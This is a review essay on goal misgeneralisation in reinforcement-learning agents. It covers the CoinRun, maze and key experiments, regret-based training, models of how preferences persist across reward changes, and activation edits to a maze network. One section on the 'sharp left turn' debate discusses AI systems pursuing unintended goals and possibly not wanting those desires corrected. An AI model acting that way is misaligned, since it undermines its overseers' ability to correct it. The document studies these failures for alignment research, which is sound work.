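Belrose and Pope's view allows for some edits to succeed, since a bundle of heuristics may well include parts that affect the destination. Their argument about the resources a general slot requires makes such a slot unlikely in an agent trained on one goal. They differ much less from Wentworth about agents trained on many goals, because varied training would make the slot worth those resources. The most direct test would be to train the same network once with a single goal and once with many, and compare how easily each version can be redirected to a goal that neither has pursued before.

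## Behavioural experiments on agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

Researchers have deliberately produced goal misgeneralisation by training an agent in a simple game, changing one feature of the game and watching where the agent goes. These experiments record only behaviour, but they are relevant here because some accounts of them describe the agent as having a goal and using its skills to pursue it.

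### Two ways to fail in a new situation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a failure of skill, in which an agent stops doing anything useful out of distribution. The paper's conference slides illustrate a failure of skill with a platform game in which changing the image contrast corrupts what the agent sees.

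To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's trajectory τ, the path it takes. Either it is pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device", a fixed rule d with no objective. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over devices

Here η is the weight that the observer gives each possibility in advance. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new situation and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories.

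A test of the definition used scripted paths on a 20 × 20 grid instead of a trained network. One script always took the shortest path to the square where the goal had been in training, and the definition assigned a probability of 0.9999 that it was a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for another script, which wandered at random unless it crossed one memorised path, which it then followed.

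### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on competently to the end of the level.

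Agents missed the coin much less often in the test when just 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Increasing that percentage reduced the misses further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues measured how often by counting the times an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins over 1,000 episodes. It is therefore unclear whether the coin influenced where these agents went. Shah and colleagues also found that training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level was enough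 for agents to find coins anywhere in it.

In the maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese in the top-right corner, and it kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner brought them near the cheese anyway. Mini and colleagues later studied the network of an agent that also kept going to the corner, and Turner argues that this agent has no single goal.

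In a second maze task, the agent trained on yellow diagonal lines in random places, so the goal was no longer linked to location. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Colour mattered more than shape, though the training reward favoured neither.

The keys-and-chests task tested whether an agent would pursue a means to its reward as an end. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest takes one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top-right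 corner of the screen. This suggests a tendency to approach anything that looks like a key, more than a plan to own keys.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it correlates with the reward in training and is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. They also note that the training levels must be varied enough to teach a robust skill, since otherwise the agent may memorise sequences of actions.

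### The actor and the critic learn different things

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had not learned to assign value to the coin either.

They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An actor that sought high estimates would have stopped just before the wall, or gone back there after passing through.

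Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted its behaviour wrongly. The actor and critic share convolutional layers in these agents, and the result makes it less likely that both use a single goal encoded in those layers. They still might, because the far side of the wall was unlike anything in training, and the critic's low estimates there may simply be errors.

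### A definition that requires no inner goal

Shah and colleagues offer a broader definition of goal misgeneralisation that applies to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if it can learn to do the task well there with little tuning compared with training from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different one. They call their definition of capability provisional, and say that a model can meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation without representing a goal internally.

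Shah and colleagues give the example of a grid world with apples, shields and monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, but if it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In test episodes of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters partway through. The agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200.

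The agent trained on short episodes valued shields too much once the monsters were gone, but it still pursued apples. Saying that its goal was "shields" instead of "apples" would exaggerate the error.

### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how many training levels need to separate the true goal from a substitute, or proxy, goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this question formally. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the usual corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. In this setup, a small share α of training levels are distinguishing,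 and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets later are.

Standard training optimises for the average return over the training levels. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can produce any policy within ε of the best average, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may produce this policy, which can then fall more than βC short in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 1, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but whether it does depends on what the network learns most easily.

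The alternative is to minimise the maximum expected regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. Because the agent here can observe which level it is on, some policy has zero regret on every level. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those in deployment. A policy that only pursues cheese in the corner can't meet this standard, because the adversary would choose levels where the cheese is outside it.

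Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds. The cheese is usually in a corner in one and on a dish in another, while the third has keys and chests. Under standard training, agents misgeneralised until levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

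The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those more often. In the corner task, all of them avoided misgeneralisation at a share of 1%. The most successful method also makes random edits to the stored levels and uses a program that solves each level to find the best possible return. It worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

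This solver depends on detailed knowledge of each game. Without a solver, the researchers used the agent's highest return on a level as an estimate of the best possible return. The estimate was unreliable in the keys task because distinguishing levels have few chests and an agent rarely opens most of those chests by chance. As a result, the method that edits levels did worse than standard training. The adversary also works less well when distinguishing levels are extremely rare, and it cannot use them if none appears and its edits cannot create any. The approach also assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels and specify the right reward in them.

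Abdel Sadek and colleagues also moved the cheese around a single maze, keeping the walls and starting position the same. Agents trained with better methods, or on more levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner, reached the cheese in more positions. Many agents found it in some positions but not others, rather than always finding it or always going to the corner. This fits poorly with the view that training puts either "corner" or "cheese" into a single goal slot, though poor navigation could explain some of the failures.

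### Does misdirected competence show a separate goal?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent as having learned the goal "go to the end of the level". But the agent didn't stop at the end when the wall there was permeable, which casts doubt on this description. Langosco and colleagues prefer "move right", which they say the behaviour "demonstrates" in one version of their paper and "suggests" in another. It is unclear whether either description refers to something stored in the network.

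Suppose a controller has three rules: run right if the way ahead is clear, jump right over any obstacle, and time a jump to the right to clear any approaching enemy. It would reach a coin at the end of a level, run past a coin placed elsewhere and go through a permeable wall. An observer would say that it was skilled at jumping and wanted to go right. But every rule includes the direction, so making the controller go left would require rewriting all three, as with the lookup table in the worked case.

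The formal definition can classify a controller as goal-directed even if it is only a table with an action for every square. The grid test did not include such tables among its devices, which could see only what kind of cell was directly in front of them. Adding them would make little difference. If all tables are equally likely, the chance that one produces a given 20-step path is (1/4)²⁰. An agent with one of 400 possible destinations, which chooses at random between two equally good moves at each step, produces the path with probability (1/400) × (1/2)²⁰. This is about 2,600 times higher, so the definition would classify the table as goal-directed. A high p_agt means that a destination is a compact description of the agent's path, whether or not the agent stores a destination.

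An example from Shah and colleagues shows that a system whose goal is separate from its skills can also misgeneralise. An assistant learns how much a customer cares about a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The customer's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), but the assistant learns (1, −5, 2), which explains the same past choices, and books an expensive night flight. An engineer could fix this by changing the weights. The assistant and the three-rule controller are both competent and misdirected, so we can't tell from competent, misdirected behaviour whether an agent has a separate goal.

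Langosco and colleagues' mazes are harder to solve by reflex, since the way to the top right corner often begins by going left or down. The agent has to work out a route, but its method could still have the corner built in. Each maze has exactly one route between any two squares, so a network could find the route by repeatedly blocking off dead ends, except for the corner and the agent's own square. If each layer did one round of this, every layer would contain the exception for the corner, and no single part of the network would hold the destination.

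The yellow-line agent is better evidence that an agent represents its current target separately from its route-finding skill. Its training targets appeared in random places, so it had to find routes to different locations. It could also find routes to a gem, which it had never seen in training. However, its standing preference for yellow could still be fixed in the layers that recognise objects.

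Some further behavioural tests would help to distinguish reflexes from a separate goal.

| Test | Undivided reflexes | Separate goal |
|---|---|---|
| The only way to the right-hand end first leads left | The agent gets stuck | It takes the detour |
| Researchers retrain the agent to go left in levels without enemies, then add enemies | It reverts to jumping right, or jumps badly | It avoids enemies while going left |
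| Researchers retrain a maze agent to visit a few new squares, then test others | It improves mainly near the squares used | It can learn any other square with very little training |

A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests a simpler test, which is to change where the agent starts or which edge counts as the end of the level. This would distinguish an agent that always travels right from one that seeks the end. But an agent could also store "as far right as possible" as a goal separate from its skills, so the test shows which goal best fits the agent's behaviour, not how the agent stores it.

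Retraining without enemies is more informative. The agent gets no new practice at avoiding enemies, so if it can avoid them while going left, its direction must depend on something shared by situations with and without enemies. Success on many untrained combinations of direction and obstacle would make a shared, changeable goal more likely, because a network of limited size can't store a separate reflex for every combination. It would not be conclusive, because a large enough set of reflexes can reproduce any finite set of behaviours.

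### Whether skills or goals generalise further

The experiments also feature in a dispute about more capable AI. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system becomes capable in domains far beyond its training but its good behaviour fails to carry over. Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so training tends towards general competence. The purpose this competence serves is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable draws the system towards what its designers want. The main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but people used their intelligence to invent condoms.

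*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that agents can correct flaws in their skills by noticing that their plans fail. For instance, code that depends on a wrong calculation may not work. An agent gets no such warning when it has a desire that its designers didn't intend, and it may not want to change that desire.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge argues the opposite, that an AI's grasp of what people want should extend further than its ability to act. The reason given is that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. One piece of evidence is that reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, are often much smaller than the systems they score and easier to train.

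In CoinRun and the mazes, the skills carried over and the intended goals did not, which seems to support Soares. But the experimenters chose changes that would have this effect. They moved the coin and left the obstacles alone, whereas changing the contrast of the picture damaged the skill. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples were built to show goal misgeneralisation and so are weak evidence of how common it is. To compare how far skills and goals generalise, researchers would have to systematically vary both the features relevant to the skill and those relevant to the goal.

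The agents' goals generalised well in one respect. The CoinRun agent moved right in new levels as reliably as it jumped. It failed to pursue the designers' goal there, but it may never have learned that goal. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, makes a similar point about the optimistic argument. A robust motivation to be helpful could guide an AI in many new situations, but only if training instilled it. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

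The CoinRun critic learned to evaluate situations without valuing the coin. This counts only slightly against Millidge's claim about judging, because the critic saw coins in just one place and learned nothing else about what its designers wanted. The 2% result is more favourable to the claim, since it suggests that an agent can learn the intended goal from a small share of training cases that separate it from the alternatives.

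One of Shah and colleagues' experiments is more relevant to the argument about self-correction. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it always had the information it needed to stop. This fits the claim that feedback from the world doesn't automatically correct a goal, though the agent may also have lacked the skill to learn from such feedback.

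More recently, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on training a language model on documents that depict AI systems behaving well or badly. The type of document affected the model's behaviour in tests close to the training material, but the effect faded in more realistic tests. This is evidence that a trained disposition may not generalise far, but it would support Soares's comparison only if skills taught in a similar way generalised further.

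Soares's "free parameter" is close to a claim that capable systems encode goals separately, since it supposes that the same competence could serve many objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model and a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, a better world model makes the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The three-rule controller, by contrast, has no separate world model to improve, and training it to jump better also trains it to jump to the right.

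## Experiments that change the reward during training

The agents in the previous section each had one reward throughout training. Researchers can also change the reward partway through and see what the agent keeps. If an agent stores its goal separately from its skills, a new reward should mostly change the goal. The agent should adapt quickly, because it already knows how to get around, and its new preferences should depend in some simple way on its old ones and the new reward.

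### Maze agents trained on two goals in sequence

Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on one goal object, or on one object and then another. Their mazes are 8 × 8 grids in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and the object start on random empty squares, so the agent has to recognise the object by its appearance and can't just learn to head for a particular corner. Each training object has one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The tests add green, the circle and the hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

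The agents are convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights, trained with PPO. An agent with two goals starts its second stage with the weights from the end of the first. Some agents also trained with a distractor, a second object in the maze that was not the goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and the full set, which includes those trained with distractors, has 298.

After training, every agent faced all 276 pairs. For each pair, Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached one object, the other or neither. They then summarised its choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

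1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object that scores 200 points more than another should therefore win 76% of the time. Brown and Young also enter "neither" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so a negative score means the agent is more likely to end up with nothing than with that object.

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. These agents therefore come fairly close to having a single ranking of objects. They could instead have chosen crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses, and no set of scores would fit all three choices.

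However, the ranking is an average over many random mazes. An agent that goes to the cross unless the ring is much nearer would still get a single score for the cross and another for the ring. The result therefore isn't evidence against shard theory's claim that an agent's preferences vary with the situation.

### Which preferences form and which survive

Agents trained on a single object usually went by shape more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred cross-shaped objects to red ones. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black objects went by shape, perhaps because the walls are black too.

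Langosco and colleagues found the reverse of Brown and Young's result: in their test with a yellow gem and a red line, colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the fact that convolutional networks tend to classify objects by shape, but the result for the agent trained on the red diamond suggests that much depends on the particular shape and colour.

Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. To test whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal, such as its color. A feature scored much higher in the agents whose first goal had included it, even though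 their second goal did not.

An existing preference could also inhibit a new one. When Brown and Young trained the red-diamond agent on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The same happened with the other agents whose two goals shared a feature. Reversing the order of training on such goals could change the agent's final preferences substantially, but order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature.

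The training curves suggest an explanation for the inhibition. Reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some agents it didn't fall at all, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. An agent that walks to anything red already earns reward when the goal changes to red crosses. Its returns are close to the critic's predictions, so training does little to teach it about crosses.

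Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking." If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the animal learns little about the tone. Brown and Young note that their mathematical model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1972 theory of conditioning that predicts blocking.

Inhibition matters for correcting an unintended goal through further training. As in CoinRun, the agent may collect full reward without learning the intended goal if another goal leads it to the same place, but here the agent learned the competing goal in an earlier stage of training.

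### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's model of these effects, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces each agent with ten numbers. It simulates how those numbers would change during training and predicts the agent's choices from the result.

The value of an object in the model is

v = φ·Sw.

φ is a list of ten numbers, one for each of four colours and six shapes. Each number is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent has its own w, which is also a list of ten numbers. All agents share S, a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix. Its entries determine how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another.

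When an object is alone in the maze, the model gives the agent a probability Π = e^v/(1 + e^v) of pursuing it. Training changes w so as to increase

J = Π + τh(Π),

where h is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when the two options are equally likely. The constant τ sets how much entropy counts. Without this second term, the value of the goal would rise forever. With it, the push on w is proportional to 1 − τv, so training stops when the value reaches 1/τ.

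Training on an object can only move w in one direction, Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The model therefore moves w in a straight line until it satisfies φ·Sw = 1/τ. This equation defines a flat surface in the space of possible w, and the line meets it at a right angle, so training takes w to the nearest point on the surface. Mathematicians call this a projection. If training runs to completion, the new w is

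w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The fraction is the remaining shortfall in the goal's value divided by the squared length of Sᵀφ. A second stage of training is another projection, starting where the first ended.

In an invented example with two features, cross and red, S has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so red is half as salient as cross. The vector w starts at (0, 0), and 1/τ is 2.

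A red cross has φ = (1, 1), so Sᵀφ is (1, 0.5), with a squared length of 1.25. To raise the red cross's value from 0 to 2, training adds 2/1.25 = 1.6 times (1, 0.5) to w, which becomes (1.6, 0.8). Multiplying by S gives cross a value of 1.6 and red a value of 0.4. Red is half as salient as cross but gets only a quarter of the value, because S affects both how far training moves w and how much value w then produces.

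Next, the agent trains on a cross of another colour, which for simplicity has φ = (1, 0). This object is already worth 1.6, so training adds only 0.4 to the first number in w, which becomes (2.0, 0.8). The value of red is still 0.4, because no red object appeared in the second stage and so training did not lower it.

Other training histories give different results with the same S and τ.

| Training history | Value of cross | Value of red |
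|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then a cross of another colour | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Cross of another colour, then red cross | 2.0 | 0 |
| Red object of another shape, then red cross | 0 | 2.0 |

The second and third agents trained on the same two objects, but only one agent values red. The last row shows an extreme version of what happened to the red-diamond agent. After the first stage, the agent already values anything red at 2, so training on the red cross adds no further value and the agent learns nothing about crosses.

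In the model, if the agent sometimes goes to a distractor instead of the goal, training also pushes w in the direction that lowers the distractor's value. The push is stronger the more often the agent makes this choice. An old preference for red should therefore survive training on blue crosses in otherwise empty mazes, but weaken if red objects keep appearing as distractors. If the model is right, removing a preference requires the preferred object to be present during training.

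### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 in S, plus τ and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of all 298 agents at once. The model calculates each agent's w from a description of that agent's training, without fitting it to the agent's behaviour.

The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops when an agent has about an 81% chance of pursuing a lone goal. The fitted S agrees with the direct comparisons. If w starts at zero, cross accounts for about two-thirds of the value of a red cross, and red accounts for slightly more than half the value of a red diamond. Oddly, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which the agents never saw in training, but barely raises the value of hollow diamonds.

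Brown and Young compared the model with several alternatives, including a memoryless version that uses only the last stage of training and an order-blind version that uses both stages but treats them as simultaneous. They measured error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed outcome frequencies, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to one-stage agents |
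|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order-blind | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Excluding near-ties, the full model identifies the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for the memoryless version. The first stage therefore has a lasting effect on preferences.

The order-blind version identifies the preferred object 87.1% of the time and achieves 99% of the full model's improvement over treating every outcome as equally likely. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the two models' errors differed by about 0.002, less than the standard error of either. The full model has a larger advantage when predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents alone. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains only a small part of the variation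 in preferences, and that their model may not describe the effect fully. The projections are therefore useful for explaining how a preference could persist or block another, but the predictive tests are only weak evidence that training works this way.

Brown and Young also tested the assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. They fitted colour and shape values directly to each agent's choices, ignoring its training, and got an error of 0.125. Fitting a separate value for every object reduced the error to 0.092. So an agent's attraction to red crosses is partly specific to that combination of colour and shape.

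All these results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and each agent was trained with a single random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to training with several seeds.

### Whether ten numbers amount to a separate goal

The formula φ·Sw has the same form as the reward φ·w in successor features, where w is the goal and a separate component, ψ, represents where actions lead. This similarity does not by itself show that the maze agents also encode their goal compactly, in ten numbers, with the rest of their 4.8 million weights encoding the skills to reach it.

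But the model has ten numbers because Brown and Young built the objects from ten features, and it has one number per feature. They also tried models of other sizes and found that the error stopped falling at eight numbers. This is unsurprising, because each object has exactly one colour and one shape. If values add up across features, nine numbers are enough to fix the values of all 24 objects, whatever happens inside the network. They would probably have needed more numbers if the objects had also varied in size and texture.

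The model also leaves out how an agent navigates and predicts only which object it reaches, so it could fit two very different networks equally well. One has a single route-finder and a small component that selects which object to approach. The other has a separate route-finder for each feature, and the feature with the strongest pull controls the agent's steps. The second network would have no shared skill to preserve if its goal changed.

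The outcome "neither" is also ambiguous. An agent that fails to reach a green circle may be indifferent to green circles, or it may try to reach them but fail because it handles unfamiliar objects badly. The score counts both as low value. This probably matters little for red crosses and more for the objects that agents met only in the tests.

Early preferences may have persisted because the second stage changed only the values in a stored list that needed changing. More general features of training could equally explain the persistence. Brown and Young say that persistence and inhibition are consistent with known effects in neural networks, such as gradient starvation and dormant neurons. In gradient starvation, features that are easy to learn dominate the updates and leave the network little pressure to learn others. Dormant neurons are units that have stopped responding to inputs. Both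 effects can occur in networks that don't store goals separately.

Brown and Young studied only their agents' behaviour, but the agents would also suit a direct test, because each two-stage agent can be compared with its first-stage version. A researcher could check whether only a few weights change between the stages, and whether the same weights change for every new object. A researcher could also train probes to read the ten predicted numbers from the activations. Most of these numbers stay constant for a given agent, so the probes would need to work across several agents that descend from one network.

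### An agent that alternates between two keys

An agent whose reward changes only once can gradually rebuild whatever it needs, but it has less time to do so when the reward changes often. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* describes an experiment in which the reward switched back and forth throughout training.

The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with three keys and an obstacle that wanders at random. One key is always blue, one is always purple and the third has some other colour. Under the blue reward, the agent gets almost 1 for picking up the blue key and 0.1 for either of the others. Under the purple reward, it gets almost 1 for the purple key instead. An episode ends when the agent picks up a key, hits the obstacle (a reward of −1) or runs out of time (a reward of 0). An agent that always picked up a random key would average about 0.4.

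The policy was a small network of four fully connected layers, with 128 units in each hidden layer, and the critic was a separate network with three layers. The reward changed every 15 rollouts. Each rollout was a batch of 512 steps from each of 32 copies of the game, so each phase between reward changes lasted about 246,000 steps.

By the end of each phase, the agent generally averaged between 0.9 and 0.95 on the current reward, so it mostly picked up the right key. When the reward changed back, its return on that colour started low and climbed again over the next 15 rollouts. At first, the agent had needed more than one phase to reach about 0.9 on either colour, so it had evidently kept something useful from one phase to the next.

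All ten random seeds gave similar results, though in some of them performance collapsed for a while after the agent had learned both objectives. It usually recovered within a few phases. Getting these results required adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, and collecting more experience in each rollout. Limiting the size of PPO's updates also helped, probably by reducing how much the agent forgot. Making the network larger often did not help.

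The grid, keys and obstacle are the same in both phases, and only the reward differs. The author infers that the network is modular in some sense and hypothesises that the policy contains a modular representation of its goal.

### What fast switching shows

The low return at the start of each phase is not evidence against this hypothesis. The agent's observations don't show which reward is in use, so no fixed policy could do well on both rewards. The agent can adapt only through weight updates based on the rewards it receives.

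The recovery is evidence against the simplest alternative, a lookup table. Three keys, an agent and an obstacle can be arranged on 16 squares in more than 500,000 ways, even ignoring the direction the agent faces. That is over twice the number of steps in a phase, so training could not have visited and rewritten every entry. The network must be applying what it learns in some situations to many others.

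This does not show that the goal is stored in a separate part of the network. Avoiding the obstacle, turning and picking up a key are useful under both rewards, so changing the reward does not push the agent to unlearn them. A network could keep these skills even if its preference for blue were spread across all four layers, as long as training could reverse that preference within 246,000 steps. The slower first phase does not rule this out, because the agent then had to learn how to play the game as well as which key to take.

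Research on other networks gives the author's guess some support. *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals* describes a 2005 study in which Kashtan and Alon evolved networks while repeatedly switching between goals made from different combinations of the same subgoals. The networks became modular without direct selection for modularity. The key experiment is structured similarly, but it trains one network by gradient descent, and its two goals differ only in colour.

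Gradient descent can also produce this kind of separation. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) studies networks with a gating layer, whose units control how much other parts of the network contribute. These networks can switch between tasks in a flexible mode or a forgetful mode. In the flexible mode, the gating units come to represent the tasks, while the other weights divide into modules that do the computations each task needs. The network can then return to an old task by changing only its gates. But these networks have a gating layer by design, while the key agent has an ordinary policy network. Its returns alone don't show which mode it resembles.

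As with fine-tuning, a useful control would be to change the skill and keep the goal, for example by swapping the left-turn and right-turn actions every 15 rollouts while the blue key stays the target. If the agent adapted to this as quickly as it adapts to a changed goal, fast switching would be a general property of the network and not evidence that it encodes its goal separately.

The author also planned to find the goal inside the network, using the copies saved at the end of each phase. One could splice part of a blue-seeking copy into a purple-seeking copy and see whether it went for blue. The more ambitious aim was to edit the network so that it sought a key of a colour it had not been trained to seek.

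Success at either would be harder to interpret than it looks, because the network receives its observations in one-hot form, so each colour has its own input with its own weights. If a network seeks blue keys, swapping its first-layer weights for blue and purple makes it seek purple keys just as skilfully. Copying the blue weights to the inputs for yellow should similarly make it go to yellow keys. This would work even if the rest of the network were only a collection of reflexes, because the edit makes the agent treat one colour as another without changing its preference. To show that the network has a separate goal, the edit would have to work at a later point in the network and leave the agent able to tell the colours apart.

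The author does not seem to have published the planned search for the goal. The closest work, by someone else, is *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, which describes attempts to redirect a larger Craftax agent. One attempt used fine-tuning followed by grafting.

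## Activation experiments on a maze-solving network

Training an agent on a changed reward can alter any of its weights, so it is hard to tell what has changed inside. Researchers can instead edit a trained network's activations while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. Mini and colleagues did this with one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to show goal misgeneralisation.

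Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the agent. In version n, the cheese was on a random free square in the top-right n × n squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the version with n = 5, which trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. At each step, the network receives a small overhead image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each move. It has no memory, so if it represents a current target, it must recompute that target at every step. The edits described here therefore apply at every step.

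The network has 15 convolutional layers. Most of the experiments concern one point about halfway through, where the activations form 128 channels.

### When the agent goes to the cheese

When the cheese is outside the training region, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes to see whether the choice was predictable. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the training region and the maze had a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

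Someone who always guessed that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

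The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The original post by Mini and colleagues shows one maze in which the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese further away.

The effect of the third distance is surprising because an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly should respond to the number of steps to it, not to the straight-line distance through the walls. Mini and colleagues had predicted this effect from shard theory, the view that training produces several drives that become active in different contexts. They take it as a sign that seeing cheese nearby helps to activate the agent's pursuit of it.

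The evidence for this effect is weak. The second and third distances are strongly correlated, and dropping the third lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a second set of 10,000 mazes, the third distance did not help in some regressions. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 versions of the agent, including this one. The third distance had no effect in three of them and a slight effect in the opposite direction in another. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

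### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues moved it around a maze and looked at each channel's activations. Channel 55 has positive values at the grid position corresponding to the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere, and the positive values move with the cheese. The researchers found 11 channels that follow the cheese like this. Setting channel 55 to zero made the agent slightly less inclined to seek cheese and had no other visible effect.

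To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

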